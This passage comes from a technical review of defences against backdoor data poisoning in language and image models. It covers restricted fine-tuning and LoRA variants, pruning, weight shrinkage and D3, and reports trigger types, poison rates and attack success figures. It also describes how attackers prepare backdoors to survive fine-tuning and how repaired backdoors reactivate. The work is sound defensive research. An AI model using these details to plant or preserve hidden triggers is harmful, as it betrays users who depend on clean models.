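Much smaller models can resist even simple attacks, as the one-million-parameter model did in 2021, but many tasks need a larger model. For a narrow task such as sorting traffic signs into five classes, a very small network may be accurate enough, and using one is an easy precaution. The defender can measure how much this helps by planting a test trigger and counting how many poisoned examples networks of different sizes need to learn it, although a real attacker may choose a trigger that is easier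 to learn.

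## Restricting how far fine-tuning can change a language model

People who need a capable language model usually cannot switch to a tiny one, but they can limit how much fine-tuning changes the model they have. If the base model is clean but the fine-tuning data contain poisoned examples, this limit may let the model learn the task without learning the backdoor. When the base model already has a backdoor, changing it only slightly by fine-tuning on clean data tends to leave the backdoor in place.

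### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) argue that a pretrained model learns poisoned fine-tuning data in two stages. In the moderate-fitting stage, it mainly learns the task, because most examples share the task's patterns. In the later overfitting stage, it also learns the trigger, which only a small share of the examples contain. Keeping the model in the moderate-fitting stage should therefore produce one that does the task and ignores the trigger. Earlier research had found a similar order with mislabelled data. Pretrained language models learned the general pattern, stopped improving for a while and only then memorised the wrong labels.

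Zhu and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-base on SST-2 film reviews, some of which contained meaningless trigger words. Accuracy on clean reviews rose before the attack's success rate did. Early in training, the model's activations for negative reviews with a trigger word overlapped with those for ordinary negative reviews. By the end, the activations for triggered reviews had formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

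They tried three ways to keep the model in the moderate-fitting stage:

- **Fewer epochs:** one or two passes through the data instead of ten or more.
- **A lower learning rate:** as little as a fortieth of the highest rate they tested.
- **Less capacity:** the defender freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small add-on module. A separate network generates all the module's weights through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, which can be as small as a single number.

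These controls worked well against inserted-word triggers. With one type of add-on module, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 reduced attack success on SST-2 from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Inserted-sentence and Bible-style triggers were harder to stop. The table shows the weakest and strongest setting of each control on SST-2, in per cent.

| Control | Setting | Attack success, sentence | Clean accuracy, sentence | Attack success, style | Clean accuracy, style |
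| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck | 32 | 100 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 94.7 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 42.2 | 92.8 | 60.9 | 91.4 |
| Epochs | 15 | 100 | 94.6 | 87.3 | 94.3 |
| Epochs | 1 | 35.2 | 90.8 | 61.8 | 93.8 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 100 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 94.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 60.8 | 91.6 | 42.2 | 91.8 |

The gap between the two stages can be short. For the inserted sentence, attack success was 35.2% after one epoch and 87.0% after two. Clean accuracy also rose over the second epoch, from 90.8% to 93.0%, so a defender who stopped training once accuracy levelled off would have ended up with a backdoored model. Cinà and colleagues' shorter training runs on ResNets also only partly reduced attack success.

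A higher poison rate weakens the defence. With a bottleneck of 1, attack success for inserted words rose only from 10.2% to 14.5% as the poison rate went from 2.5% to 12.5%. For a syntax trigger, attack success rose from 42.1% at a poison rate of 10% to 65.9% at 20%. Fewer epochs or a lower learning rate did little against the syntax trigger on AG News, a set of news items in four categories. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a trigger that changes the whole text is easier to learn than one that adds a few words. Their image tests fit this explanation. With a pretrained network, shorter training at a low learning rate sharply reduced the success of a patch trigger, but also lowered accuracy somewhat and did not stop a blended pattern.

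Some of these settings depended on the attack. When varying the number of epochs, Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high for inserted-word triggers as for syntactic ones. A real defender does not know which trigger to expect and would have to choose one setting for all of them.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items and trained one model to classify both. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 reduced accuracy on the reviews only from 94.6% to 92.2%, but accuracy on the news items fell from 95.4% to 71.2%. They present this as evidence that models generally learn common features before rare ones. It also means that blocking a rare trigger this way may keep the model from learning a rare but legitimate skill.

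### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA is the most common way to fine-tune a model with few trainable parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, full fine-tuning can change 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 8, B is 1,024 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,024, so LoRA trains only 16,384 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. A compresses the layer's input to eight numbers, and B turns these into a change in the layer's output. The update can therefore respond to only eight directions in the input.

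Eight directions can easily be enough to learn both a task and a backdoor. One row of A could detect a trigger word, and the matching column of B could push the output towards the attacker's label. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended model with LoRA, and it still learned the backdoor from 67 poisoned texts.

Zhu and colleagues also found that ordinary LoRA did not defend well under normal settings. They attribute this to LoRA giving each matrix its own low-rank update, so that the updates to the whole model can still be complex. They therefore generate all the updates through one bottleneck. However, the generating network has at least one trainable weight for every number it produces, so in principle it can produce any update even with a bottleneck of 1. The bottleneck probably works by slowing training, much as a lower learning rate does, rather than by making the backdoor impossible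 to represent.

### Adding frequency scaling and trusted examples

In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found plain LoRA unreliable. With BERT-Large on SST-2 and a poison rate of 10%, it reduced attack success from 93.6% to 31.1% when the trigger was inserted words, but only from 100% to 84.9% when it was an inserted sentence. They also argue that Zhu and colleagues' approach needs careful tuning for each attack. Their own method, MuScleLoRA, adds two components to LoRA and uses the same settings against every attack on a given model.

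The method is based on an argument about frequency, meaning how rapidly a model's output changes with its input. Neural networks tend to learn gradual, low-frequency patterns before rapid, high-frequency ones. Wu and colleagues averaged the model's outputs over texts with similar internal representations, then treated the average as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part. On poisoned texts, nearly all of the output was low-frequency, and the high-frequency part was typically about a hundredth as large as on clean texts.

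This is partly because the attack gives every poisoned text the same label, so a model with the backdoor gives nearly the same output for all of them. A backdoor is a complicated exception when a text is compared with its triggered version, but a very simple rule among triggered texts alone. A restriction that favours simple rules might therefore favour the backdoor. The frequency argument should apply less well when the attacker's label varies, as in Du and colleagues' attack, which relabelled each digit as the next one.

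Wu and colleagues conclude that models learn the backdoor faster than the task, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that models learn the task first. Both could be correct, because a model could start learning the trigger later and still finish sooner. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, the error on poisoned texts fluctuated at first and then fell rapidly, while the error on clean texts fell gradually. Pretraining and a low learning rate may also matter. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these could explain why their result differs from that of an earlier study, in which image networks learned poisoned examples first. If the backdoor forms as quickly as Wu and colleagues measured, stopping training at the right moment is difficult.

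The first addition in MuScleLoRA, frequency scaling, is meant to speed up learning of the task. In one of the model's last layers, it multiplies the compressed numbers from A by fixed factors, which run from 1 to 9 for BERT-Large. For example, sin(8x) changes rapidly with x, but a network that receives u = 8x only has to learn sin(u), which changes more slowly. The scaling changes how quickly training reaches an update, but not which updates are possible, because training could absorb the factors into A or B.

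The other addition, gradient alignment, uses a small trusted set: 96 examples for BERT and RoBERTa, and 128 for larger models. At each step, the defender computes a gradient g from the untrusted data and a gradient t from the trusted data, then projects g onto the direction of t:

p = (|g · t| / ‖t‖²) × t

The model then trains on (1 − μ) × p + μ × g, where μ sets how much of the original gradient to keep. For BERT and RoBERTa, μ rises from 0 to 0.1 during training. Suppose t = (1, 0) points towards the task and g = (3, 4), where the 4 is a push towards the trigger. Then p = (3, 0), and with μ = 0.1 the model trains on (3, 0.4), which keeps the full push towards the task and a tenth of the push towards the trigger.

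The table shows what each component contributed for BERT-Large on SST-2. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, except in the last row, which gives clean accuracy averaged over the four attacks.

| Trigger | No defence | LoRA alone | Alignment alone | LoRA and scaling | LoRA and alignment | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted words | 93.6 | 31.1 | 89.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 14.8 |
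| Inserted sentence | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 75.2 | 36.8 | 27.3 |
| Syntax | 90.2 | 42.2 | 86.6 | 44.7 | 27.9 | 17.5 |
| Bible style | 78.5 | 66.7 | 74.7 | 54.5 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 86.5 | 90.6 |

Alignment hardly helped when all the weights were trainable, so even a small part of the original gradient was evidently enough for the model to learn the backdoor. Combining alignment with LoRA greatly reduced attack success for every trigger except inserted words, but clean accuracy was almost five points lower than with LoRA alone. Adding the scaling recovered most of this loss and reduced attack success further.

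With RoBERTa-base on SST-2, the full method did better than Zhu and colleagues' controls against every trigger except inserted words, where attack success was 13.3%, compared with 7.9% for their best result. It reduced attack success to 20.3% for syntax and 20.6% for Bible style, while the best result Zhu and colleagues reported for each was 42%. A clean model also gives the attacker's answer to some rewritten texts, but these lower rates suggest that such mistakes do not account for all of the 42%. The improvement lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points.

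On Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, MuScleLoRA reduced attack success to between 10.6% (inserted-word trigger) and 39.0% (Bible-style trigger). With plain LoRA, attack success stayed above 93% for the sentence and style triggers. MuScleLoRA kept accuracy on clean inputs above 94%.

For the larger models, however, Wu and colleagues kept μ at 0 throughout, so the 128 trusted examples alone determined the direction of each step and the untrusted data affected only its length. The method may therefore have worked mainly because the model learned very little from the poisoned data. The baselines did not include a model trained only on the trusted examples, so it is unclear how much the untrusted data contributed.

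The source of the trusted examples also affects the results. When Wu and colleagues took them from IMDB, a different collection of film reviews, attack success on BERT-Large rose from 17.5% to 30.2% with the syntax trigger and from 21.2% to 33.9% with the style trigger, but fell with the inserted sentence. They describe the overall effect as small. They also acknowledge that the right scaling factors depend on the model, so a defender has to find them by experiment.

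### Why LoRA may resist backdoors but not wrong labels

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares plain LoRA with full fine-tuning and develops a theory of how they differ. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of two examples' gradients and describes how much training on one example affects the output for the other.

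In a single layer with inputs x and x′, full fine-tuning contributes x · x′ to the kernel. LoRA starts with B at zero, so at first only B can learn. B receives the inputs after A has compressed them, so LoRA initially contributes (Ax) · (Ax′). For a layer with 1,024 inputs, rank 8 and the usual random starting values for A, this is on average 8/(3 × 1,024), or about 0.3%, of x · x′. Any difference between x and x′ that A discards has no effect on LoRA's contribution.

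A backdoor attacker wants to change the model's answer to a triggered text without changing its answer to the clean version, so the gradients of the two versions must point in different directions. LoRA leaves fewer directions available, so Liang and colleagues expect fewer triggers to work. But an attacker who assigns wrong labels at random to lower accuracy does the most damage when the gradients of the poisoned examples interfere with those of clean examples. Having fewer directions should therefore make LoRA more vulnerable to this attack.

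Liang and colleagues prove that LoRA scores lower on two measures of complexity, but they argue only informally that lower complexity means fewer triggers work. Their proof assumes an infinitely wide network whose kernel stays constant during training, which corresponds to the lazy training that Seddik and Seddik studied.

Their experiments mostly agree with the predictions. They fine-tuned BERT-large on six two-class language tasks, using LoRA at rank 8, and repeated each run five times. To plant the backdoor, they added a short string of punctuation to the end of some training texts and changed the label. LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on tasks including SST-2 and QQP (a set of question pairs), but about the same on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical. When they flipped labels at random instead, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. The difference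 was small on SST-2, larger on QQP, and grew with the poison rate.

Changing LoRA's rank showed the same trade-off. LoRA resisted the backdoor less at higher ranks, up to 512, but wrong labels did more damage at low ranks, below about 16 on SST-2. Liang and colleagues also predicted that smaller random starting values in the matrix A would make LoRA more resistant to backdoors and less resistant to wrong labels. Smaller values did help against backdoors, but they made little difference to the damage from wrong labels.

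To resist backdoors, they advise using the lowest rank that performs well enough on the task. Annotators' ordinary mistakes resemble randomly flipped labels, so a very low rank may reduce accuracy on messy data even if nobody has attacked it. Wu and colleagues also found high attack success rates in their tests of plain LoRA, so LoRA is not safe even if it has an advantage over full fine-tuning.

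### A backdoor already in the base model

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studies a different situation, in which the attacker plants a backdoor in the base model and the defender then fine-tunes that model on clean data. The defender wants fine-tuning to overwrite the backdoor, so using a method that makes only small changes, such as LoRA, is a disadvantage. This is why the paper seems to reach the opposite conclusion about LoRA.

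Luong and Chen planted backdoors in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA using 1,500 poisoned examples with correct labels. The attacker had no access to the defender's data, so the examples came from similar datasets. Attack success was above 95% before clean fine-tuning. The table shows attack success for BERT-large after clean fine-tuning, in per cent. CR is a set of customer reviews, and the last column shows results for Luong and Chen's method, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA).

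| Clean dataset | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | Word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 10.5 |
| CR | Word | 43.2 | 92.6 | 2.7 |
| CR | Sentence | 27.7 | 84.2 | 1.5 |
| CoLA | Word | 99.6 | 100 | 4.9 |
| CoLA | Sentence | 100 | 100 | 60.1 |

LoRA left attack success at 84% or higher across all three models. Full fine-tuning usually removed more of the backdoor, but it still left attack success above 98% on CoLA for every model and trigger, and between 9.4% and 77.6% on SST-2.

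### Why the old backdoor survives

Luong and Chen argue that the main problem is the strength and direction of LoRA's update, whereas other researchers had mostly blamed its low rank. They measure a matrix's strength by its largest singular value, σ, which is the greatest length the matrix can give to an input of length 1.

Their theory covers a linear classifier. For a triggered input, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label. The frozen weights W and the update BA each contribute to it, with the update multiplied by a constant s:

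1. The backdoor in W contributes a negative margin of −ρ₁ × σ(W), where ρ₁ is between 0 and 1. (This and the next expression leave out a factor that cancels.)
2. The update contributes at least s × (ρ₂ − ρ₃) × σ(BA). Here ρ₂ describes how strongly the update favours the correct label on the clean version of the input, and ρ₃ is the most that adding the trigger can take away.
3. The total is positive, so the correct label wins, if s > ρ₁/(ρ₂ − ρ₃) × σ(W)/σ(BA).

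The last step requires ρ₂ to be larger than ρ₃. (Luong and Chen assume that the backdoor's negative margin is at least as large as in step 1, but the threshold is only valid if it is no larger.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ(W) is 20, σ(BA) is 0.5, ρ₁ is 0.5 and ρ₂ − ρ₃ is 0.25. The threshold is then 2 × 40 = 80. Typical values of s are much lower, such as the 16/8, or 2, that Liang and colleagues used. Luong and Chen found that the LoRA update was far weaker than the pretrained weights in every layer of BERT and RoBERTa. When they multiplied the finished update by larger and larger constants, attack success stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, as the theory predicts. However, a factor of 128 also reduced clean accuracy.

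One suggested reason for LoRA's weak update is that the base model can already do much of the task. One backdoored BERT classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them, so LoRA had little left to learn. This cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA started at 51% accuracy on SST-2, about as good as guessing, and LoRA still left attack success at 100%.

### What the regularised version changes

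Luong and Chen make three changes to LoRA so that the update is strong enough to outweigh the backdoor:

- **Dropout on the pretrained weights:** during fine-tuning, they randomly switch off about 10% of these weights, so the update has to learn more of the task itself.
- **A penalty on shared directions:** this discourages the update from using the same directions as the pretrained weights, which might include those that respond to the trigger. It has to target only some of these directions, because a square matrix of full rank uses all of them and the update would shrink to zero.
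- **Rescaling after training:** they multiply the update in each layer by σ(W)/σ(BA), which makes its largest singular value equal to that of the pretrained weights.

Dropout seems to matter more than the penalty. For LLaMA on SST-2, dropout alone reduced attack success from 100% to 23.0% for the word trigger and 12.8% for the sentence trigger, while the penalty alone left it at 77.5% and 98.4%. With all three changes, attack success fell to 2.3% and 11.9%. The sentence trigger was harder to remove from RoBERTa. Dropout alone left attack success at 65.7%, but all three changes reduced it to 17.1%.

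Clean accuracy was usually close to that of ordinary LoRA, and training took at most 17% longer per step. The defense's main weakness was against the sentence trigger on CoLA, where the attack still succeeded 60.1% of the time on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa.

The defense also works less well if the dropout rate is too low or too high. For LLaMA with the trigger word, a rate of 5% instead of 10% left attack success at 54.1%. At 30%, clean accuracy fell to 88.6% and attack success rose sharply again. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could notice the loss of accuracy at 30%, but might not notice that 5% had left much of the backdoor in place. Luong and Chen leave tests against newer adaptive attacks to future work.

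### An untrusted model and untrusted data

A defender who trusts the base model but not the fine-tuning data has reason to use a low rank, a low learning rate and few epochs. If the defender trusts the data but not the base model, these settings would help preserve any existing backdoor, so a stronger update is the better choice.

These recommendations conflict when the defender trusts neither the base model nor the fine-tuning data. Luong and Chen's rescaling strengthens everything the model learned in fine-tuning, so if that data were poisoned, rescaling could strengthen a new backdoor too. MuScleLoRA restricts what the model learns from the new data, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on clean base models. They list fine-tuning a poisoned model on poisoned data as a problem for future work.

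## Pruning and shrinking a model after training

A defender may suspect poisoning only after training a model, or may have downloaded a model that someone else trained. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and may be impossible for a downloaded model. Several defences therefore change the poisoned model's weights to remove the backdoor, usually using a small set of trusted data.

### Fine-Pruning

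Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed the best known of these defences in *Fine-Pruning*. They reasoned that a network can only learn a backdoor if it has spare capacity. The BadNets experiments had shown that triggered inputs activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean inputs, so removing these neurons should remove the backdoor. In an image network, a "neuron" here means a channel, the output of one filter (a small block of weights) applied across the whole image.

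1. The defender runs trusted inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. The defender removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the trusted set falls too far.
3. The defender fine-tunes the pruned network on trusted inputs.

Fine-tuning alone can leave the backdoor in place. If a neuron's output is zero on every clean input, its gradient is also zero, so training on clean data does not change its weights.

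Liu and colleagues tested the method on face recognition with sunglasses as the trigger, spoken digits with a noise pattern, and traffic signs with a sticky note. The table shows attack success and clean accuracy in per cent. When they only pruned, they stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

| Task | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after both |
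| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Spoken digits | 77.0 | 13 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 84.9 | 87.3 |

The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop because any wrong answer counted as a success. In all three networks, the backdoor kept working until the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer. An attacker who expects pruning can weaken the defence.

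Later tests cast doubt on the idea that backdoors occupy dormant neurons. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested the pruning step alone against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points and still left attack success at 78.6% or higher. Fine-tuning the pruned networks then reduced attack success to between 0.7% and 78.7%. Against a blended pattern, attack success was 8.3% after pruning and fine-tuning, compared with 82.2% after fine-tuning alone. Pruning may have helped mainly by damaging the network, which made fine-tuning change the remaining weights more.

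### Large weights as a sign of a backdoor

Other methods look for neurons with unusually large weights. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) measure how strongly a neuron responds to the trigger by its trigger-activated change, the average difference between its output on clean images and its output on the same images with the trigger added. A defender cannot calculate this without the trigger, but Zhu and colleagues found that it was closely correlated with the norm of a neuron's weights in all ten attacks they examined.

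They suggest that large weights let the trigger's features override the ordinary ones. Cinà and colleagues' linear classifiers also needed larger weights to learn a backdoor.

Zheng and colleagues use this pattern to prune a network without any data. They treat each channel's output as a function g of the input image. The channel's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

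for every pair of images x and x′. If L is 3, changing the image by a distance of 0.5 can change the channel's output by at most 1.5. A channel that detects a small trigger should have a large constant.

Calculating L exactly is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound. For a channel in layer l, the bound is the size of the channel's own weights multiplied by σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁), where σ(W) is the largest singular value of a layer's weights W. This holds for networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and never enlarges a difference. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. For a convolutional layer, Zheng and colleagues arrange each channel's weights as a matrix and use its largest singular value as an approximation.

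They remove every channel whose value exceeds the layer's mean by more than u standard deviations. They set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. If a layer had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit for u = 3 would be 1.6.

Averaged over seven attacks on a ResNet-18, this reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. Pruning took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. In tests at different poison rates, the weakest result was against a clean-label attack, which still succeeded about 10% of the time after pruning. Zheng and colleagues give the poison rate for that run as 1% in their text, but their table lists the result in the 10% row. The table's rows are probably swapped, because the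 figures in the 1% row nearly match those of the main experiment, which used a 10% poison rate.

The right value of u varies with the network. For one VGG design it was about 9, which did not work for the others. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general. A defender with no trusted data can use a value in that range, but cannot tune it for an unusual design or check whether the pruning has damaged the model.

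### Large weights that do little for the task

Useful neurons can also have large weights, so Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, compare a filter's norm with its contribution to the ordinary task, measured by how much the loss on clean data rises when they remove the filter. Most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters that contributed equally to the task. Some filters served both the task and the backdoor.

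The method needs a trusted set of about 1% of the training data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, and has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the network to do worse on the trusted images, with a penalty on large weights. This shrinks the weights that serve the task and makes the backdoor filters stand out.
2. Multiply each filter in this copy by a mask between 0 and 1. Choose the masks that minimise the clean loss plus λ times the sum of each filter's norm times its mask.
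3. Return to the original network and use masks between 1 and 2, this time rewarding large values. Filters that the task depends on receive high masks.
4. Add the two masks for each filter and remove the 30 filters with the lowest totals.

The second step penalises each filter it keeps in proportion to the filter's norm, so it tends to remove large filters that do little to reduce the clean loss. With λ = 0.0005, the value Li and colleagues used, keeping a filter with norm 5 adds a penalty of 0.0025. That filter should be masked to zero if removing it would raise the clean loss by only 0.001, but kept if removing it would raise the loss by 0.2. A filter with norm 0.5 adds a penalty of only 0.00025, so it should stay even if it reduces the loss by just 0.001.

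Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 99.4% to 4.0% and clean accuracy from 92.9% to 92.2%. (These averages are calculated from the individual results; the published averages for the undefended networks do not match them.) The method did worst against DFST, an attack in which the attacker also controls the training, leaving attack success at 20.4%. Backdoor filters in such attacks can have small norms, so the first step is necessary.

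The same measurements can help show whether a model has a backdoor. After the first step, a filter's norm and its usefulness remain correlated in a clean model, but the correlation weakens sharply in a backdoored one. This test identified backdoored models 98% of the time across six attacks.

The method works less well when there is less poison, unlike weight penalties and clipped gradients. With 2,500 images poisoned by a BadNets patch, it reduced attack success to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. With 250, attack success was still 10.4% and accuracy fell by nearly seven points. When the attack relabelled each class as the next one, also with 250 poisoned images, the method reduced attack success only from 63.5% to 44.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that backdoor neurons are hard to distinguish from clean ones when poison is rare.

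They also assume that whoever trained the model used weight decay or similar regularisation, so any large weights that remain must serve some function. In a weakly regularised network, large weights are weaker evidence of what a neuron does.

### Shrinking large weights instead of removing them

Zhu and colleagues keep all the neurons and change how the defender fine-tunes them. A backdoored model already fits clean data well, so its gradients on trusted examples are small and ordinary fine-tuning hardly moves its weights. Their method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each training step has three parts:

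1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a batch of trusted examples.
2. Estimate the small change to the weights, ε, that would raise this loss the most.
3. Calculate the gradient again at the changed weights, and use it to update the original weights.

The limit on ε is relative to the size of each weight. If w is a weight and g its gradient, the change to that weight is proportional to w² × g. For two weights of 4 and 1 with equal gradients and a limit of 0.1, the method changes the first by 0.39 and the second by 0.02 before calculating the new gradient. Neurons with large weights, including the backdoor neurons, are therefore disturbed more and move further during training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, norms fell throughout the layer, and fell most for the neurons whose norms had been largest.

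With a trusted set of 5% of the training data, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 2.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%, and Fine-Pruning to 21.7%. FT-SAM did not lower average accuracy on clean data. With 1% of the data, it kept the success rate below 5% for every attack, but accuracy usually dropped by one to three percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success rate fell from 89.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%.

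### Moving away from the poisoned weights

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) introduce a method (D3) that does not look for large weights. They first examined the effect of ordinary fine-tuning by testing models along a straight line from the poisoned weights to the fine-tuned weights and beyond. Most of the backdoors they tried still worked at the fine-tuned weights, but farther along the line attack success fell considerably while the clean loss hardly changed. Luong and Chen found a similar effect when they multiplied a LoRA update.

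Wei and colleagues explain this with a second-order approximation. If the poisoned weights are at a minimum of the backdoor's loss, moving a distance t along the line raises that loss roughly in proportion to t². But a loss can be flat in some directions around its minimum, and moving in one of those directions would not weaken the backdoor.

D3 looks for weights as far as possible from the poisoned ones, subject to a limit on the clean loss. In practice, it minimises

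−distance + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε)

where ε is the clean loss that the defender will tolerate and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. To avoid overfitting the small trusted set, D3 measures the distance only in selected layers, by default the final linear ones. It also constrains the norm of those weights. Without this constraint, training could increase the distance by making all the weights larger or smaller, which would not change the predicted class.

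A norm penalty pulls weights towards zero, whereas D3 pushes them away from the poisoned solution while limiting their size. Take a two-weight classifier with a weight of 3 on the task and 4 on the trigger. A clean input from the negative class has values (−1, 0) and its triggered version has values (−1, 1), so the triggered total is −3 + 4 = 1, which gives the positive label the attacker wants. Halving both weights reduces this total to 0.5, but the label stays positive. D3 might instead keep the norm at 5 and change the weights to 3 and −4. The clean total is still −3, but the triggered total is now −7, so the attack fails.

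Wei and colleagues tested D3 on CIFAR-10 with a trusted set of 5% of the training data. They also tested attacks in which the attacker had prepared the poisoned model to withstand fine-tuning, by choosing weights that can change slightly without weakening the backdoor. The table shows the remaining attack success in per cent, with the most strongly prepared attack in every second row. Before any defence, attack success was at least 89.7% in each case. WaNet uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger.

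| Attack | Prepared for fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | No | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| BadNets patch | Yes | 71.2 | 54.8 | 1.2 |
| Blended pattern | No | 96.1 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Blended pattern | Yes | 82.2 | 91.9 | 2.7 |
| WaNet | No | 17.1 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| WaNet | Yes | 21.4 | 18.9 | 1.5 |

D3 kept clean accuracy above 90% in all six cases, but its results depend on how it balances distance against accuracy. Raising λ from 10 to 40, which puts more weight on clean accuracy, left attack success for the blended pattern at 23.4%.

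Some of D3's results look too good. If a clean ten-class model with 93% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly, it would put about 0.8% of the other classes' images in the attacker's class, yet D3's figure for WaNet is 0.04%. After the repair, the trigger may push the model away from the attacker's class. In the two-weight example, a triggered + input totals 3 − 4 = −1, so the trigger still causes a mistake, though not the one the attacker wanted. A plot of one repaired model shows triggered images grouped with their original classes, which is evidence against this explanation, but Wei and colleagues' three measures do not include accuracy on triggered images.

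### Lower complexity or the right neurons?

Pruning makes a network smaller, and FT-SAM shrinks its weights, so both could work by lowering model complexity. They could also work by changing the neurons that carry the backdoor.

The pruning results support the second explanation. A standard ResNet18 has about 4,800 filters, so removing 30 takes away less than 1% of them and probably leaves plenty of capacity for another backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues tested pruning alone, it removed enough capacity to lower accuracy by about ten points, but it removed the wrong neurons and the backdoors survived. D3 is also hard to explain as a reduction in complexity, since it removes no neurons and does not rely on shrinking the weights.

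FT-SAM is harder to classify because it shrinks all the neurons in a layer but the large ones most. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues more broadly that moving a model to a smoother minimum removes the backdoor. It reports that backdoored models settle in sharper minima than clean ones, meaning that small changes to their weights raise the loss more quickly. But FT-SAM often failed against Wei and colleagues' prepared attacks, which put the backdoor in a flat region, so backdoors do not have to be sharp, though they may usually be.

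Matched comparisons would give clearer evidence. A researcher could remove the same number of neurons from each layer at random, or use an ordinary weight penalty to reach the same total norm as FT-SAM. If these controls removed the backdoor equally well, lower complexity would be enough to explain the effect. A researcher could also train the repaired model on a backdoor with a new trigger. A model with too little capacity for exceptions should have difficulty learning it, while a model that has lost only the old backdoor neurons should learn it about as easily as a clean one.

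### Backdoors that return after further training

A low attack success rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, trained repaired image networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Fewer than 1% as many images contained the old trigger as in the original attack, which would mean fewer than 25 if that attack had poisoned 2,500.

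All the practical defences that Min and colleagues tested, including FT-SAM, quickly lost much of their effect. Attack success returned to about 82% on average for adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that are especially sensitive to changes in their weights. Models that had never contained the backdoor did not learn it from the same images, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of it. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors by altering the inputs, without changing the repaired model.

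One repair, fine-tuning the model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, did keep attack success low after the extra training. A defender would need to know the trigger to do this, but the result helped to explain why the other repairs failed. This one had moved the model further from the poisoned weights, along a path that affected the backdoor, while the others had left it too close. That supports the reasoning behind D3, which they did not test, and suggests that the direction of the move matters as well as the distance.

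More recent tests on other kinds of model also found backdoors that survived pruning. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of text-retrieval models, a backdoor survived magnitude pruning of 30% of the weights followed by fine-tuning on clean data. Magnitude pruning normally removes the smallest weights, so it may miss a backdoor that relies on large ones.

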